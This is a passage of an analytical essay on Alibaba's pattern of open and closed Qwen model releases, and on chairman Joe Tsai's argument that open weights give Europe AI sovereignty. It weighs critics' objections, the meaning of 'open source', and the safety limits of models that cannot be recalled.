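| August 2023 | Qwen-7B | open | Zhou, that autumn: smaller companies prefer small models |
| October 2023 | Tongyi Qianwen 2.0 | closed | Tsai: Alibaba aims to be the "most open cloud" |
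| 2024 | about 100 Qwen2.5 models, up to 72 billion parameters | open | Wu: AI will transform the physical world |
| Early 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | closed, with a plan to open it | Tsai: open models make AI more democratic |
| April 2025 | eight Qwen3 models, up to 235 billion parameters | open | Zhou: staying closed is riskier |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max, over a trillion parameters | closed | Wu: Qwen will be the Android of AI |
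| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | open, with a reported charge for large users | Wu, in September: models, chips and cloud are the foundations |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | closed, with smaller Qwen4 models to follow | Tsai, in Wuzhen: open models make AI sustainable and inclusive |

Qwen3-Max, an earlier Max model, was closed, but the introduction to the Geopolitechs transcript wrongly calls it Alibaba's "largest and most powerful open-source model to date". The same introduction invites readers to use the model through the API or the Qwen Chat website. Alibaba's own account of the conference (2025) calls it the company's largest and most powerful language model, without the words "open-source", and directs businesses to Model Studio, its platform for using models on its cloud.

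The confusion over Qwen2.5-Max probably comes from Alibaba's plan to release the model, reported in an early 2025 newsletter that the Marburg page reproduces. Alibaba seems never to have released it. The largest open Qwen2.5 model that Alizila's *Joe Tsai on Alibaba’s AI Leadership* described in February 2025 has 72 billion parameters.

Some of the executives' statements have added to the confusion about which models are open. In July 2025, Ye Jieping said that Qwen had achieved "full-scale and full-modality open-sourcing", according to China Daily. Two months later, Wu told the Apsara audience that Alibaba had opened more than 300 models "across all modalities and sizes". These did not include Alibaba's largest model, which it offered only in the form that Wu called primitive and which it launched at the same conference. The open models still covered an unusually wide range, from models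 for phones to ones that need a large server.

Qwen3.8-Max broke with Alibaba's practice of keeping its Max models closed. Alibaba previewed it in July 2026 and claimed it was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claims it's second only to Claude Fable 5* (2026). In early August, DW (2026) described the model as a sign of Chinese companies' continuing focus on open weights, which was fair for those companies as a group but not for Alibaba's Max models.

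Reuters reported that Alibaba planned to charge large users of Qwen3.8-Max. The charge would directly address the loss of revenue to rival cloud companies, which might have to share some of what they earned from selling the model at scale. Individuals and small companies could still use the weights for free. The charge would also stretch the term "open source", which normally means that anyone may use the software for any purpose without paying its maker.

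### A retreat, or the usual practice

In April 2026, Bloomberg Opinion columnist Catherine Thorbecke was already writing of Alibaba's "retreat". Thorbecke (2026) gave a financial explanation: Alibaba had reorganised its AI research team and was looking for ways to cover its costs, and charging for its most advanced models was one way out of a price war. She expected Chinese open models to remain dominant for years, and saw DeepSeek's next release as the real test of whether others would follow Alibaba. By August, DW was discussing DeepSeek's V4-Flash as one of several open-weight models, so a general retreat had not happened.

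Alibaba then did the opposite of what the column described and released Qwen3.8-Max. It also opened a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash, which gave outsiders an early look at the next generation's architecture. 李 (2026) reports in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* that this design cut training costs by nearly 90 per cent. If Alibaba were giving up on openness, it would have had a good reason to keep the design private.

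On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model. Bloomberg reported that the company claimed its performance rivalled that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The decision looks more like a return to normal than a retreat, unless it is compared only with Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba has sold its largest model and given away smaller ones since October 2023. Google, Tsai's other example of a full-stack company, does much the same, with closed Gemini models and smaller open ones.

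The executives have said little about how they decide which models to keep closed. Zhou told LatePost that his team chose the sizes of the eight open Qwen3 models to suit everyone from individual developers to large businesses, but he did not explain why the largest model of the previous generation had stayed closed. A possible commercial reason is that free small models attract developers and a closed large one earns money from those who need more. Tsai's remarks in Dubai are consistent with this, but he referred to Qwen as a single model, saying that "our Qwen model is open source".

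So far, the better reading seems to be that Alibaba is following its usual practice, but the size of its planned models is a reason for caution. Alibaba plans to expand its Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 models to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters. If it keeps the free models at about the size of the largest open Qwen3 model, the best Qwen model people can download will fall further behind the best one they can pay to use, even if Alibaba never closes anything it has opened. For about three months in 2026 there was no such gap, because Alibaba's best released model, Qwen3.8-Max, was free to download. The gap now depends largely on how good the smaller Qwen4 models turn out to be and on whether Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max once it has a successor to sell.

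## The argument from national independence

AI sovereignty is the ability of a country or region to use AI without needing a foreign supplier's permission. By mid-2026, Tsai was recommending Qwen's open weights as a way to achieve it, mostly to audiences in Europe. A year earlier, he had argued that competition between countries was the wrong thing to worry about.

### From Singapore to Wuzhen

At a CNBC forum in Singapore in March 2025, Tsai said the real AI revolution was between open and closed models "rather than between nations", according to Alibaba's summary (Alibaba, 2025). He argued that a few dominant corporations would control AI if models stayed closed, while open models would let small businesses and individuals build their own applications. His concern was control by companies, so an American open model would have addressed it as well as a Chinese one.

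Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, brought countries into the argument in a talk at the University of Hong Kong on 5 November 2025 (HKU Business School, *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai Spoke on Technological Drivers of China’s Economic Growth*, 2025). He said open models lower costs and therefore suit countries short of money and talent, the *South China Morning Post* reported in *China's AI firms scaled up on open-source models*. Zhou had made the same argument about small firms in 2022. Tsai did not yet argue that open models would protect these countries from anyone.

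The argument shifted on 18 June 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. Davies (2026) reported in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* that the US government had suspended access to the latest models from the American company Anthropic a week earlier. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, responded that the country "must have its own tools", according to ARY News' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France*.

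Tsai told the VivaTech audience that sovereignty meant both technological independence and data privacy to Europeans. He said they feared a "kill switch", a foreign country's power to turn off technology they relied on, and had just seen "a very live example", according to the transcript *Joe Tsai on the Future of AI* (2026). He argued that open models solved both problems.

In Singapore Tsai had set national rivalry aside, but in Paris he treated the supplier's nationality as the problem. He also said that Chinese companies were driving the open-source movement and that "all the American players" had closed their models. The claim about American companies was wrong, since Google and Meta both publish open models, but it turned his contest between open and closed models into one between China and the United States. His Singapore and Paris positions are compatible if open weights make users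 independent of the developer, whatever its nationality. But then a European buyer would have no particular reason to choose a Chinese model over an open one from the French developer Mistral, unless the Chinese model was better or cheaper.

Tsai's claim grew stronger over the summer. In Paris he had called open source "one of the approaches" to "some degree of sovereignty" and said it was not the only one. At the Wave by Vento conference in Turin on 7 October, he called it "the only way to go" (Constantin, 2026, *Joe Tsai*). The Paris version is easier to defend, because Europe could train its own models and keep them closed. Tsai himself had also mentioned in Paris that the maker of a closed model can agree to let a hosting company run its weights privately.

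He also warned the Turin audience that a change of government can lead one country to cut off another's supply of technology, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by IT之家 (2026) in *阿里巴巴蔡崇信：开源是欧洲发展AI的最佳选择*. He therefore advised Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and to train and run models on it. 陈 (2026), in *阿里巴巴蔡崇信最新发声：AI将变成隐性基础设施*, adds that he thought well of Europe's new "neo cloud" companies, which specialise in renting out AI computing.

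Tsai said in Wuzhen on 3 November that only open source could make AI widespread. *乌镇峰会“开源” 传递哪些声音* (唐 and 张, 2026) reports that the World Internet Conference had made open source the centre of its official theme for the first time. Tsai argued that open models would end the monopoly of a few technologically powerful countries, and that they were especially valuable for developing countries and for languages with few speakers. *蔡崇信：AI只有开源开放，才能普惠普及* (三言财经, 2026) reports that he also attributed Chinese companies' preference for open source to a spirit of Chinese innovation that puts the common good above private gain. Chinese party media had been using "open source" in a similar way for some months. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* cites a *People's Daily* commentary that called Chinese-style modernisation a kind of "open-source" modernisation.

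胡 reported that Tsai presented his sentence about open source as a consensus. Taken literally, the sentence is false, because ChatGPT became widespread as a closed service, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model 13 days later. Liu Dayiheng of the Qwen team made a narrower and more plausible claim at the same conference, saying that open models reach areas closed ones rarely serve, such as small languages, unusual hardware and machines without an internet connection.

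### Weights, machines and data

Tsai never set out the whole argument in one place, but his remarks in Paris and Turin together make its steps clear. A supplier can cut off access to an API at any time, and its government can order it to, but neither can take back a model that a firm has already downloaded.

If a German machine-tool maker downloaded the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model onto its own server, its copy would keep working even if Alibaba deleted the original from every website. The firm could also train the model further on its own production records without sending them to anyone. Tsai considers such records a European strength, because many countries there still have a large industrial base and manufacturing data is valuable for training.

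Training an existing model further can be fairly cheap compared with building one. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites DeepSeek's disclosure that its R1 model cost $294,000 to train on 512 Nvidia processors, and compares this with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American models cost. But the $294,000 covered only turning an existing DeepSeek model into R1, so it is a better guide to what a country might spend on adapting a strong open model than on making one. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen.

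Independence is harder to secure for the machines that run a model than for the model itself. In Hong Kong Tsai had compared using a hosted model to staying at a hotel, where guests pay for a room and extra services and are spared the trouble of building. But the owner can close the hotel. In Paris he pointed out that companies using the open Qwen model "could also buy compute from us", and in September Alibaba announced new cloud regions in Finland, the Netherlands and Turkey, according to Euronews' *Alibaba to open new cloud regions in Finland, Netherlands and Turkey* (2026). A firm that ran Qwen there could move its weights elsewhere, but until it did, Alibaba could switch off the machines. Two weeks after that announcement, Tsai gave advice in Turin that was better for Europe's independence than for Alibaba's sales.

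Even a European data centre needs processors, and governments can withhold those too. James Anderson, the investor who interviewed Tsai in Turin, asked about American limits on chip supplies to China, and Tsai agreed that they had pushed Chinese companies to innovate. Installed processors, like downloaded weights, keep working after a government cuts off supply, but the processors eventually wear out.

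### "You can't"

In Paris, Christophe Jakubyszyn of the French business newspaper *Les Echos* asked Tsai how Europe could trust China when a Chinese company might one day cut off access or stop a model from working. "You can't", Tsai answered. He explained that nobody can rely on a foreign government's word that it will do nothing harmful. But he said Europe had all its eggs in one basket and could get a second basket now, even if it later made its own. Caixin's *In AI Pitch, Alibaba Chairman Urges Europe to Look Beyond U.S. Tech* (2026) also reported the two-word reply.

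He conceded more than he needed to, because a few minutes earlier he had said that a downloaded Qwen model would have "nothing to do with Alibaba". If that is right, users don't have to trust China to let them keep running a model they have already downloaded. They do need that trust for anything they have not yet downloaded and for any service that runs on Alibaba's computers. The table separates the uses that require trust from those that don't.

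| If a foreign supplier withdraws | A firm that used its API | A firm with the weights on its own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the current model | ends | continues |
| The firm's data | has passed through the supplier's computers | has stayed with the firm |
| Further training on local data | ends | continues |
| Newer models | unavailable | unavailable |
| Terms for any later model | the supplier decides | the supplier decides |
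| Knowledge of the original training data | only what the supplier disclosed | only what the supplier disclosed |

The second basket also leaves Europe dependent on two foreign suppliers, though it reduces the damage from an American cut-off, provided that China does not impose one at the same time. Lecornu wanted France to have its own tools, and Tsai was offering something to use until it did.

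### Whether one dependence replaces another

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, objects to presenting this as sovereignty. Its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* argues that "uncritical adoption" of Chinese open-weight models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". It adds that Europe is badly equipped to run such models alone. The EU hosts 5 to 6 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75 per cent in the United States, and has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineering vacancy. A company that adopts open weights also has to build or buy the safety tools and compliance systems that come with a closed service.

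Tsai could best reply that the two kinds of dependence are very unequal. When an American supplier cuts off an API, its customers lose the model that day. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Qwen users would keep the models they had already downloaded and would have time to find or train a replacement. The Centre accepts much of this. It recommends running open-weight models on European infrastructure for cyber defence because that would keep security data out of foreign clouds.

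How much time they would have depends on how fast the technology improves. The Centre cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about three months on average. A country that stopped getting new models would fall further behind every month. Anyone who downloaded Qwen-7B in August 2023 can still run it, but hardly anyone would choose it for serious work today. Chinese developers could also stop releasing open models for business reasons, without an order from Beijing. ChinaTalk argued that they lacked the money to match American spending and were turning to closed models to earn it.

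So the objection holds for the next model and is much weaker for the current one. The Centre proposes using some of the EU's public procurement, worth about €2 trillion a year, to support European developers of open-weight models, without obliging governments to choose an open model where a closed one is clearly better. Tsai's remark that Europe may develop its own basket is compatible with that. The disagreement is over how carefully Europe should treat Chinese models in the meantime. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre are already testing them alongside American and European systems, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*.

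### The dispute over the term "open source"

Tsai calls Qwen "open source" throughout these speeches. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has stricter criteria. Its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, told a VivaTech panel in 2025 that open-source AI must include the training code and, unless that is impossible, the data, according to its *Open Source and the future of European AI sovereignty* (2025). Most Qwen models are only open-weight by that standard.

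A defender of Tsai could answer that the missing parts do not affect the kill switch. Developers also rarely release those parts, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes, so Europe would have few models to choose from if it waited for ones that met Maffulli's standard.

Sovereignty can mean being able to inspect and rebuild a model, as well as use it without interruption. Open weights give a government control over its copy and let it test how the model behaves. But it cannot inspect the training data to find out why the model avoids a political subject, or whether somebody planted a hidden instruction there. It also cannot train an equivalent model from scratch if the supply ends, and the missing data and code would help it do so.

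The licence matters as well. Maffulli complained that Meta's licence for Llama kept Europeans from using the model freely, although Meta promoted Llama as open. Many Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such exclusion. Alibaba cannot revoke that licence for copies already released, but it can choose different terms for each new model. In Paris, Tsai said Alibaba "can't" charge for the open Qwen model. Within two months, Reuters reported that Alibaba planned to charge large users of Qwen3.8-Max.

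Jean-Baptiste Kempf, the technology chief of the French cloud company Scaleway, told the same 2025 panel that only open source would keep Europe from being left behind. Tsai said something similar in Turin 16 months later, but Kempf hoped for models that people could fully reproduce and own collectively, which Alibaba does not offer.

### Safety and misuse

The maker of an open model cannot withdraw it after release, which protects users from a kill switch but also applies if the model is dangerous. Tsai's five speeches don't address this problem, and neither do Wu's and Zhou's main statements on open models. Tsai came closest in Wuzhen, where, according to 孙's *AI被闭源控制不能普及怎么办？* (2026), he said that solving the problems of AI ethics and governance would take everyone's cooperation.

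Liu, who ranks below these executives, was much more direct at the same conference. *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (贾, 2026) reports that he acknowledged that open models carry extra risks. Once they spread, their maker cannot recall them or fix them as it would an online service. They also lack a hosted model's external filters, so their safety depends largely on training that someone with the weights can find ways to undo. The Centre for Future Generations reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models whose safeguards were deliberately removed. It also says that Alibaba and DeepSeek released models comparable to one that OpenAI had delayed for safety testing, without presenting equivalent evaluations.

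The Centre wants stricter evidence of safety before the release of more capable models. Liu opposed a similar proposal to grade models by capability and restrict the strongest. He said people may underestimate today's models, because better training methods could bring out hidden abilities years later. He thought laws and industry rules should provide the remedy. (*开源开放激发全球创新活力* (崔 and 王, 2026) attributes the point about hidden abilities to DeepSeek's Gao Xi.) The point about hidden abilities is a fair criticism of grades based on a single test. But if a model may have such abilities, that seems a reason for more caution before an irreversible release.

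Liu also argued that openness helps defenders because more researchers can study an open model and organisations can use it to protect their networks. The Centre agrees about the defensive uses but points out that attackers get the same model. When researchers find a flaw, Alibaba can fix it in the next version but cannot make anyone replace the old one.
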